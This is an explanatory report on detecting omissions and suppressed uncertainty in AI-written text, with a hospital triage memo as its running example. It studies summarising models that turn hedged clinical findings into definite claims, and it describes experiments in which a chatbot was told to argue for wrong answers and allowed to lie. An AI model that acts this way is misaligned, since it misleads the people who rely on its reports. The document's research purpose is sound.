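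Lists can also include things that a good answer does not need. Unchecked programming tests written by models rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. Discarding every set of tests that rejected one program known to be correct brought this down to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. The hospital could similarly try its list on a memo it already trusts. Any item the memo fails may be unnecessary, though the list may still have gaps even if the memo passes every item.

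### Estimating what nobody listed

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals they can't see all at once, gives a rough estimate of how many points are still missing. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and lets them go. The biologist then makes a second catch and uses the share of marked fish in it to estimate what share of the lake's fish were caught the first time.

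Suppose an emergency doctor and a senior nurse separately list the points that the triage memo should make. The doctor has 12, the nurse has 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The doctor found 8 of the nurse's 10 points, which suggests that she finds about 80% of all points. If her 12 points are 80% of the total, the total is 15:

estimated total = (points on list A × points on list B) ÷ points on both = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.

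Together they have named 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different points, so the estimate implies that about one is still missing. The calculation doesn't identify the missing point. It is also imprecise with such short lists, and a standard formula gives a margin of a little over one point either way.

If the longer list of 14 points includes the original ten and the memo makes none of the new ones, its unweighted coverage falls from 70% to 7/14, or 50%. A fifteenth point that the memo also omits would lower coverage to 7/15, or 47%. The memo is the same in each case, so a coverage figure means little unless readers can see the list it is based on.

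The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a point more likely to be on the other. Two similar models would probably break this assumption by listing and missing the same points. The table keeps the lists at 12 and 10 points and shows how the estimate changes with their overlap.

| Points on both lists | Different points named | Estimated total | Estimated number missing |
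|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

In the last row, every point on the shorter list is also on the longer one, so the formula gives zero missing points. If 20 points were required, that estimate would be eight too low. Running the same model again does little to fix this. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, ten attempts by the same model together found at most 55% of the accepted answers.

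Human experts overlap too, because some points occur to almost everyone. In RubricAtlas, one report covered 51% of the questions on average. If the reports were independent and every question were equally likely to appear, three would cover 1 − 0.49³ ≈ 88%, but they covered 79%. Part of the shortfall arises because coverage varies between types of report, but some probably comes from experts raising the same obvious questions.

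The estimate can also be too high. A doctor and a software engineer might share only three points because they know about different things, which would give an estimate of 12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40. Failing to notice that two differently worded points are the same also inflates the estimate, as does counting points the board doesn't need. But with two similar models, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so a result of "nothing missing" is not reassuring.

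### When a checklist misses the better answer

Besides covering the required points, a good answer may weigh them well, show how they interact or make a persuasive recommendation. Experts can recognise these qualities without being able to list them in advance, which is the main argument for asking them which of two answers is better instead of giving them a checklist.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, following instructions that varied six features together, including completeness, precision and depth of analysis. The lawyers scored some answers against checklists that legal experts had written for each task, and compared others in pairs.

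| | Comparing two answers | Scoring with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the answer of higher intended quality came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparing answers did better than checklist scoring on both measures and took less than half the time. The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgement, because they combine many lawyers' verdicts on each task. One lawyer comparing two answers picked the one intended to be better about two-thirds of the time, while a checklist score put it ahead slightly more than half the time.

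The checklists did poorly partly because roughly three-quarters of the comparisons on individual items were ties. An item that every answer passes, or every answer fails, does not help rank the answers, but it may still belong on a list meant to measure coverage. If three memos all omit the point about children, the board needs to know that, even though the item cannot rank the memos.

A more serious problem is that the answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Voters often favour longer answers, so the lawyers could have been responding partly to length. To test this, Yang and colleagues kept the "excellent" answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer than them. Lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the new ones. They preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time in the new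 ones.

The researchers separated the effect of length, L, from everything else that favoured the excellent answer, Q, by assuming that the rewrite changed only the direction of the length effect:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L ≈ 0.133, which leaves Q ≈ 0.070. About two-thirds of the original 20-point advantage over chance was associated with length. The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were equally long. That is not far above the checklists' 54.2%, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of judgements.

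The assumption behind the equations may be wrong, because the rewritten answers had more room for useful analysis and some may have improved. If so, the lawyers had good reason to change their minds, and the calculation exaggerates the effect of length itself. The reversal test covered only comparisons, so it does not show whether the checklists would have ranked the rewritten answers any better.

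The study gives a hospital a reason to ask a doctor which of two memos is better, in addition to checking both against a list, but no reason to drop the list. Yang and colleagues varied completeness together with five other features, so their results don't show which method is better at finding omissions. A comparison also produces a winner even when both memos leave out the same critical point.

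## How can suppressed uncertainty be detected?

The triage memo earns the same coverage score whether it presents the tool's 88% agreement with senior clinicians as one study's result or as a settled fact. To detect suppressed uncertainty, an evaluator has to check whether the text omits doubt found in its sources or in the model's varying answers. The sources may be tentative, as when a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia". The model may also be unsure, which shows when it gives different answers to the same question.

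Detecting suppressed uncertainty takes more than one test. Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers vary won't reveal the problem if the model drops the word "possible" every time it summarises a report. Comparing the summary with the report would reveal that omission, but there is no source to compare when the model answers from memory.

### Hedges before and after

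The most direct test is to find the hedges in a source and look for them in the output. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, did this with 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They paired each "cue", a phrase that expresses how sure the writer is, with its "target", the condition or finding it describes. In "possible pneumonia", "possible" is the cue and "pneumonia" is the target. The 9,184 pairs fall into five levels.

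| Level | Examples of cues |
|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "ruled out" |
| Probably present | "likely", "suspicious for" |
| Possibly present | "may", "cannot exclude" |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "workup for" |

Three models then wrote two versions of each document, a summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues scored the results with two main measures:

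- Target Retained Rate = pairs whose target appears in the output ÷ all pairs in the source
- Uncertainty Retained Rate = pairs that keep their original level ÷ pairs whose target appears in the output

Suppose a note contains 20 pairs. The summary mentions 11 of the targets and keeps the original level for five. The Target Retained Rate is 11/20 = 55%, and the Uncertainty Retained Rate is 5/11 ≈ 45%. The summary preserves both the target and its level for only five of the 20 pairs, or 25%.

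The models' real summaries were about this good when the prompt contained only the basic task. A second, "guarded" prompt added instructions to rely on the source and keep hedged statements hedged.

| Model and task | Targets retained, basic prompt | Guarded | Uncertainty retained, basic prompt | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55% | 68% | 43% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50% | 62% | 46% | 63% |
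| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53% | 59% | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33% | 37% | 34% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47% | 48% | 39% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48% | 51% | 38% | 48% |

With the basic prompt, the models turned 38% to 45% of the retained targets into definite statements and made at most 2.2% of them more doubtful than the source. The versions for patients were worse. This is a problem because patients are less able to check the evidence, and readers tend to be more confident in a claim when its wording is more definite.

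The guarded prompt raised the Uncertainty Retained Rate by 7 to 19 percentage points. General requests for accuracy had mostly backfired when Peters and Chin-Yee tried them on research summaries. The guarded prompt may have worked better because it named the fault, though the models and tasks also differed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually recognise the hedges it failed to keep. When Du and colleagues showed it one pair at a time with definitions of the five levels, it chose the right level for 78.4% of 500 pairs. BERTScore, a common automatic measure of similarity in meaning, would not have exposed the problem, because it was around 82% in every condition while the Uncertainty Retained Rate ranged from 34% to 63%.

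These rates measure more than lost doubt. About 35% of the pairs (3,233) are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which contain no doubt. Changing one of them to "pneumonia" would be a commission error. Between 7% and 16% of the retained pairs fall into none of the published categories (kept their level, became definite, moved towards certainty or moved away from it). A rule-based program extracted the pairs, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample correct on average.

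The Target Retained Rate does not measure coverage either, because nobody decided which targets a summary needed to include. The search also probably missed some plain-language rewordings, which could partly explain the low figures for the patient versions.

### Which hedges disappear?

Doctors hedge in fairly standard phrases, but people hedge differently when they talk. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compares transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about medicine with summaries by a small Qwen2 model. It counts conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I feel that", separately from formal ones, such as "probably" and "it is considered that".

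Conversational hedges fell from more than 45 per 1,000 words to about nine, while formal hedges rose to only about five. The summaries therefore sounded more like a textbook, but not simply more assertive, because words expressing certainty also became rarer.

Some of the lost hedges probably didn't matter. One entry on the conversational list means "kind of", which people often say out of habit, so deleting it may not remove any doubt about the medicine.

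The summaries misled a second AI model that had to label each video real or fake. It mistook one of the 64 fake videos for real when it read the full transcripts and 32 when it read the summaries. Lost hedges may partly explain this, but the summaries also had less emotional language and more institutional and technical terms, which could make a false claim seem more authoritative. One author assigned all the labels, and only ten videos were real.

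Lists of cue words also miss doubt expressed in other ways. In the triage example, the hedge is "in a study at two hospitals", which contains no word like "may" or "possible". A program that looks for cue words would not detect the omission if the memo left this phrase out. It would also miss an overstated claim in the study itself if the memo repeated that claim faithfully.

### Asking the same question ten times

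When a model answers from memory, an evaluator can look for doubt by asking the same question repeatedly. The usual measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers, with the model's randomness turned on so that they can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "3%" and "three in a hundred" count as one.
3. Find the share of answers in each group, p(c), and calculate

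semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose the hospital asks a model, without giving it the study, what share of seriously ill patients the tool rated as non-urgent. Six of ten answers are 3%, three are 5% and one is 8%. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The maximum for three groups is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when the answers split evenly.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
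|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

If the memo states flatly that the tool rated 3% of these patients as non-urgent, it hides from the board that the model gave another figure four times in ten. Training does little to encourage the model to disclose this, since most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". But entropy alone doesn't prove suppression. It would be the same if the memo disclosed the doubt with the words "The figure may be 3%, but I could not confirm it."

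Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which users of commercial systems often cannot see. The worked example only counts answers, which seems to work almost as well. When *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) tested both versions on an old, small model, their AUCs for separating wrong answers from right ones differed by at most 0.013 on five sets of questions.

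A sample of ten answers can miss rarer ones. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from about 60% of such samples (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Larger samples take more compute, and even ten answers plus the original take about 11 times as much as one, according to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). *SENECA* (2026) proposes estimators designed for small samples.

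### When variation isn't doubt

In recent tests, semantic entropy worked fairly well on simple questions and less well on others. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each question had one correct answer, several correct answers or too little information to answer.

Their score measures how much discarding the answers with the highest uncertainty improves the accuracy of the rest. Discarding answers at random scores 0, and ranking them perfectly scores 1. The table compares semantic entropy with asking the model how confident it is.

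| Questions | Semantic entropy | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.589 | 0.611 |
| Several correct answers | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.444 | 0.422 |
| All three kinds | 0.425 | 0.319 |

One question with several correct answers was "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that named each side half the time would always be right, yet its entropy would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error. A model may stick to one reading, so its entropy stays low even though it should have asked what the user meant.

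Asking the model for its confidence takes far less computation than semantic entropy, and here it did slightly better on clear questions. But *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation* tested models that also process images and found that their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is therefore a risky substitute for semantic entropy unless somebody has tested it on the same kind of task.

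Other ways of measuring disagreement may do better than semantic entropy. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Deg and EigV, which measure how similar the answers are to one another, did best overall. But in tests by Goloburda and colleagues, versions of these methods scored 0.555 and 0.580 on questions with one correct answer, no better than semantic entropy. Ou and colleagues also found that results depended on the task, so a hospital can't assume that the best method for trivia will work on its memos.

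Sorting answers into groups is part of the difficulty. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second but not vice versa, so they count as different answers even though both can be true.

Length is a bigger problem when the answer is a memo. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports one test in which the number of groups with distinct meanings increased with the average length of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Ten long memos will almost always differ in meaning, so each forms its own group and the entropy is almost always 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. An evaluator would have to split the memo into separate claims and test each one.

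Learning where the variation comes from can also help. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) changes one thing at a time and calculates the entropy of the resulting answers. If the answers vary mainly when the researcher rewords the question, the wording is the likely problem, and the user could make the request clearer.

### Errors that never vary

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy of its answers is zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues studied such errors in answers to science and trivia questions in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's first, wrong answer.

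Semantic entropy did well at separating correct answers from errors that were not self-consistent, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models. For self-consistent errors, its AUC was only 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. This follows almost directly from how self-consistent errors are defined, because they have zero entropy and no correct answer can have less.

The frequency of such errors is therefore more informative. Among the Qwen and Llama models that Tan and colleagues tested, larger models made far fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. This means a larger share of their errors were ones that repetition can't reveal. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that models repeated unanimously were wrong. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both papers,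 so these rates may not hold today.

The finding also complicates a result from Ou and colleagues, who found that larger models had lower estimated uncertainty. Low entropy doesn't prove that the larger models know more, though they may.

Checking with a different model offers some protection against self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference by training a small program to detect the original model's errors from a second model's internal activity as it processed the answer. Combining this program with a similar one for the original model raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A hospital can't do this with most commercial chatbots, which don't expose their internal activity, but it can put the same question to a model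 from another company.

Repeated answers can also all leave out the same point. If none of ten memos mentions children, they contain no claim about children that could differ, and the entropy of every claim they do make could be zero. Comparing repeated answers reveals only the points that some versions include and others omit, as in the clinical notes that Kernberg and colleagues generated three times from the same transcript.

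### Does "probably" mean the same thing twice?

A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them differently from people, as long as it used them consistently. If a model always said "perhaps" when its confidence was high and "probably" when it was low, a reader could learn what each word meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency.

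For each sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question. An AI judge decided how many of them contradicted the sentence, and the model's confidence was

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ additional answers).

They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given hedge, and called this average the hedge's marker internal confidence. Suppose a model uses "probably" in three sentences, and each sentence is compared with ten additional answers. If one answer contradicts the first sentence, two contradict the second and six contradict the third, the confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, so "probably" has a marker internal confidence of 0.70. Liu and Cohan also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

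Within one dataset, the model's average confidence when using a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge, with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. Applying the average from one dataset to another raised the error to between 12 and 29 points. A reader who learned what a model's "probably" meant in trivia would be less able to interpret it in science.

The hedges were also hard to tell apart. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence levels by their mean, which gave 0.08 to 0.29 depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the lowest, at 0.08, and GPT-5 scored 0.16. If Gemini's hedges averaged 80% confidence, most would lie within about six points of that.

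This may be partly because the models had high confidence in nearly everything. If a model gives almost the same answer each time, its hedges have little variation to express. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence within a task generally ranged from 0 to 1. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a few sentences with very low confidence would produce that range even if confidence were high in all the rest.

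For most models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but not much from which hedge it uses. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets only when Liu and Cohan included sentences without a hedge. Leaving those sentences out lowered the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no such drop.

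Like semantic entropy, this method infers confidence from agreement between answers, so it cannot flag an error that a model repeats without a hedge. The measured confidence is high, and the unhedged wording matches it. The prompt also asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence, so the results may not apply to long reports with paragraph-length caveats.

### Sources that disagree

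A model can also suppress doubt by reporting only one side of a dispute between its sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) describe asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether everyone should get vaccinated. It replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, even though some of the documents it had retrieved described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies.

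Their method splits an answer into separate claims and checks each claim against every source. A source can support the claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is

ConflictScore-Count = claims in conflict ÷ all claims,

and lower is better. A second score averages the share of relevant sources that contradict each claim, so that it reflects how one-sided the evidence is.

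Suppose the hospital supplies four studies and the memo says, "The tool shortens waiting times." Three studies support this and one contradicts it, so the claim is in conflict, with a share of 1/4. An ordinary accuracy check might pass the claim because at least one study supports it. If the memo instead says, "Waiting times fell in three studies but rose in a fourth," each study supports at least part of the sentence. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, so the sentence is scored as having no conflict.

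They first checked whether a model could find conflicts. On 2,293 test items, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified 90% of the claims in conflict and correctly judged that 98% of the others were not. They then gave three models sources that disagreed on 100 contentious subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict under three sets of instructions.

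| Model | No mention of disagreement | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules on hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The instructions made almost no difference, whereas the guarded prompt clearly helped in the clinical benchmark. This may be because a clinical note already contains a hedge, such as "possible pneumonia", which the model only has to keep. When two confident sources disagree, the sources may not contain a hedge, so the model has to detect the disagreement and add one.

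Another explanation is that some good reports score badly. The detailed rules required models to attribute information to its source, so a model might write that one study found shorter waits and another found longer ones. If the program splits this into two claims, it may count each as conflicting, even though the report stated the disagreement plainly. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility. The roughly 50% in the table is therefore not the share of disputes that the models hid.

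The method also treats all sources as equally reliable. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues told models about conflicts in the evidence and let them revise their answers to multiple-choice questions. This improved accuracy slightly overall. But in one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It then changed its answer because several misleading documents said that chewing was illegal too.

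A more basic weakness is that the score covers only what the answer says, so it can reward omissions, just as a penalty for wrong claims can. If two of a memo's four claims are in conflict, deleting both lowers the score from 50% to a perfect 0%. The score also can't reveal a dispute if the search returned sources from only one side.

### Hedging everything

A developer who rewarded hedges could end up with the opposite fault, which is hedging too vague to be useful. The triage memo might say, "Results may vary, and further evaluation may be appropriate." This is true of any tool in any hospital, so it doesn't help the board decide about this one.

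A hedge is informative only if the model uses it for some claims and not for others. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 80 are right. The table compares two ways of hedging them.

| | Hedged claims that are right | Unhedged claims that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim hedged | 80 of 100 (80%) | None to compare |
| Only the 30 most doubtful hedged | 15 of 30 (50%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |

A reader can use the hedge in the second row to decide which claims to check first, but the hedge in the first row gives her no information beyond the model's overall accuracy. Measuring calibration would not reveal this difference. If the model attached "80% likely" to every claim, its calibration error would be zero, but she still could not tell which 20 were wrong.

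Some of the tests above can reward empty hedges. A count of cautious words goes up with every "may". ConflictScore could find no conflict in the sentence "Studies of the tool have reached different conclusions", though the sentence gives neither the conclusions nor the reasons they differ. The clinical benchmark is less likely to reward empty hedges because it also counts hedges that are stronger than the source's. In its results, over-hedging is rare when models rewrite clinical text, but those models had a source to follow. A model that answers from memory, or is instructed to be careful, might behave differently.

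Liu and Cohan provide the closest evidence on such instructions. Their prompt told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this kind of prompt makes hedges, as people read them, match a model's confidence better. In all four models, the differences between the hedges shrank. The measure of spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made the hedges less useful for telling one level of the model's confidence from another. Liu and Cohan did not test whether readers found the hedges emptier.

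An evaluator can test whether a hedge is specific by checking whether it would fit a memo on another subject. "Further evaluation may be appropriate" could appear in a medical memo or one on parking charges. A specific hedge would be "The study enrolled no children, so the 88% may not hold for a quarter of our arrivals," which identifies the figure in doubt, the reason for the doubt and the patients affected.

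## What helps readers find the gaps?

Checking the thirty statements in the triage memo is tedious, but the board knows it will take two and a half hours at five minutes each. A search for missing points has no such limit. A person who writes a memo usually knows which subjects she considered and left out. A reader who gets the memo from a model doesn't know whether anything is missing, where to look or when to stop.

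An unsuccessful search is also only partly reassuring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the memo lacks a critical point, and an hour's search would find such a point 40% of the time. If the first hour turns up nothing, the chance that a point is missing is still

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 38%.

If each later hour of searching is as likely as the first to find an existing gap, the chance that a gap remains falls to 26% after a second hour that finds nothing and 18% after a third. Each additional hour lowers that chance by less than the previous hour did.

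Real reviewers can't check everything. In the user study for *U-Lens* (2026), a tool for managing doubt in long AI answers, 18 participants had a limited number of checks and chose which statements to use them on. But they chose among statements on the page, which would not include a missing point.

### What people say they check

Most people say they check AI output. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025, matching the sample to the US population. Of these, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. In 890 usable answers to an open-ended question about checking, 75% of people said they check at least sometimes, while 24% said they rarely or never do. Some of those who don't check said they use AI to save time.

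About 25% said they compare the output with other sources, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. People described their habits in their own words, so some may have left out methods they use. Checking only when something looks suspicious is a poor way to find omissions. Comparing sources works better if the reader searches for the topic rather than the specific claim. A board member who looks up the 88% figure will only confirm it, but one who searches for problems with triage tools may learn about the children.

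The survey also asked how often AI gets facts wrong, invents information, makes claims that experts would reject, makes typos or ignores instructions, but it did not ask how often AI leaves information out.

### A second opinion from an AI

A reviewer short of time could ask another AI for help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers. Some questions were about facts, and others asked whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. The researchers combined three people's answers by taking the most common one.

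Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason. The table divides the questions by whether Sonnet got them right when it answered separately. The figures in the middle row are calculated from the others that Shi and colleagues report.

| Questions | People alone | People with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
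| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

The average barely moved because a gain and a loss nearly cancelled out. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, where people improved by 7.3 points, and wrong on 34.7%, where they got worse by 16.1 points:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points.

With the other aid, a Gemini model split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

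The 36.7% and 20.6% are how often people were right when Sonnet, answering separately, was wrong. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports the figures correctly but misdescribes them as the share of an AI's mistakes that people caught. People working alone never saw Sonnet's answer, and the candidate answers shown to the others could differ from it.

Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. On two sets of questions, both aids lacked web search while the models used for scoring had it. Still, people made poor use of the alternatives they saw. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, which is worse than choosing at random. Perhaps Sonnet's reasons for its top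 answer were the most persuasive, or people were already inclined to make the same mistake.

People and AI can still complement each other, because they make different mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to believe the unaided people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between the two using measures of confidence in 260 configurations, but even the best rule for each configuration averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

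They consider it more promising to show reviewers evidence without the AI's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in earlier work by Jain and colleagues. For the triage memo, an assistant could list who took part in the study without saying whether the memo is sound. The board member might then notice for herself that the study included no children.

### When the assistant is always wrong

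People might learn from experience how far to trust an assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for.

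In the third experiment, the chatbot was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the correct answer the participant had been most confident about. Average confidence in these answers was 95%. The table shows how often the chatbot talked people out of them.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
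|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make people more resistant to the chatbot. The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, the chatbot persuaded about 90% of people on questions they were unsure about, regardless of how accurate its previous answers had been.

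People noticed some of the chatbot's false claims. In the first four conversations without feedback, when it disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet they trusted it no less in the last conversation.

Feedback made an unreliable chatbot much less persuasive, but it made a reliable one more likely to mislead people when it erred. After four confirmed right answers, the chatbot's wrong answer persuaded 67% of people to abandon a correct one. People learn from feedback how often an assistant is right, but not whether it is right this time. A board that has received ten good memos may therefore check the eleventh less carefully for gaps.

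These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Feedback also came within minutes, as it did in the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave. The hospital could get early feedback by asking the model for a memo on software it bought five years ago, without saying what happened next. Staff could then compare the memo with the problems they have had since.

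### Writing a list before reading

Before opening the memo, a reader can list the points she expects it to cover, then check the memo against her list. If five board members do this separately, the group is more likely to think of each point than one member alone. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of thinking of children. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. If reading the memo first keeps their attention on its seven subjects and lowers each member's chance to 10%, the group's chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

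Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing the AI's. The evidence for doing this comes mainly from decisions with a right answer. The suggestion is based on work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they accept advice. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), researchers have studied most such strategies as aids to decision-making, and less often for writing with AI.

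People can still be talked out of a correct answer after committing to it. This happened to many participants in the chatbot experiments, even though all of them had given an answer and a confidence rating beforehand and had been warned that the advisor might be wrong. The experiments had no group without these precautions, so they can't show how much the precautions helped. Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to be persuaded. In the third experiment, each additional 10 points of confidence went with about 24% lower odds of being persuaded, though confident people may also have known more.

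Listing required points is a different kind of commitment, and it might work better for finding omissions because it gives the reader specific things to look for. It takes perhaps fifteen minutes per person, and members who know little about emergency medicine will write short lists.

### Marking the doubtful claims

An interface can also show uncertainty next to individual claims. For example, it could shade the waiting-time figure if the model gave a different one when asked again, so the board would know where to start checking. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording matched to a model's confidence helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but marks within the text have had less encouraging results.

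*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment on where to show uncertainty. Marking individual tokens as uncertain made people agree with the AI more, but there was no evidence that it made them better at detecting errors. Marking relations, the connections a text asserts between things, led people to click fewer links, run fewer web searches, and report relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty marks. People seem to have used the marks as a substitute for checking.

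Marking the uncertain parts of an answer can also give readers false confidence in the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate uncertainty for each part of an answer, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats every time, because comparing its answers reveals no disagreement. Marks can't show omissions at all, because a missing point has no text to mark.

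Even a plain percentage can be ambiguous. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. Many said confidence alone was not enough information.

### Counting the sources

An interface can show how much evidence supports the text instead of how uncertain the model is. Zhang and colleagues propose a sidebar called Provenance Density, which counts verified claims and names their sources. They had 81 people rate short texts on silk, matcha or quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were true, and others contained made-up details such as a "Hua Dynasty".

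| Display | Fabricated texts | True texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance Density | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The sidebar helped people a great deal, but the researchers had set it to be correct every time, so they present the result as the most such a display could achieve. The topics also differed between conditions, which may have affected the ratings. For example, every fabricated text with the sidebar was about matcha.

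The real score is much less reliable. A program splits the text into claims, searches the web for each one and calculates

score = (1 − P) × tanh(⅕ × sum over claims of (support for the claim)^1.2).

Here P is the share of contradictory pairs among five answers to the same question, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Support for a claim is higher when reputable websites contain its key terms.

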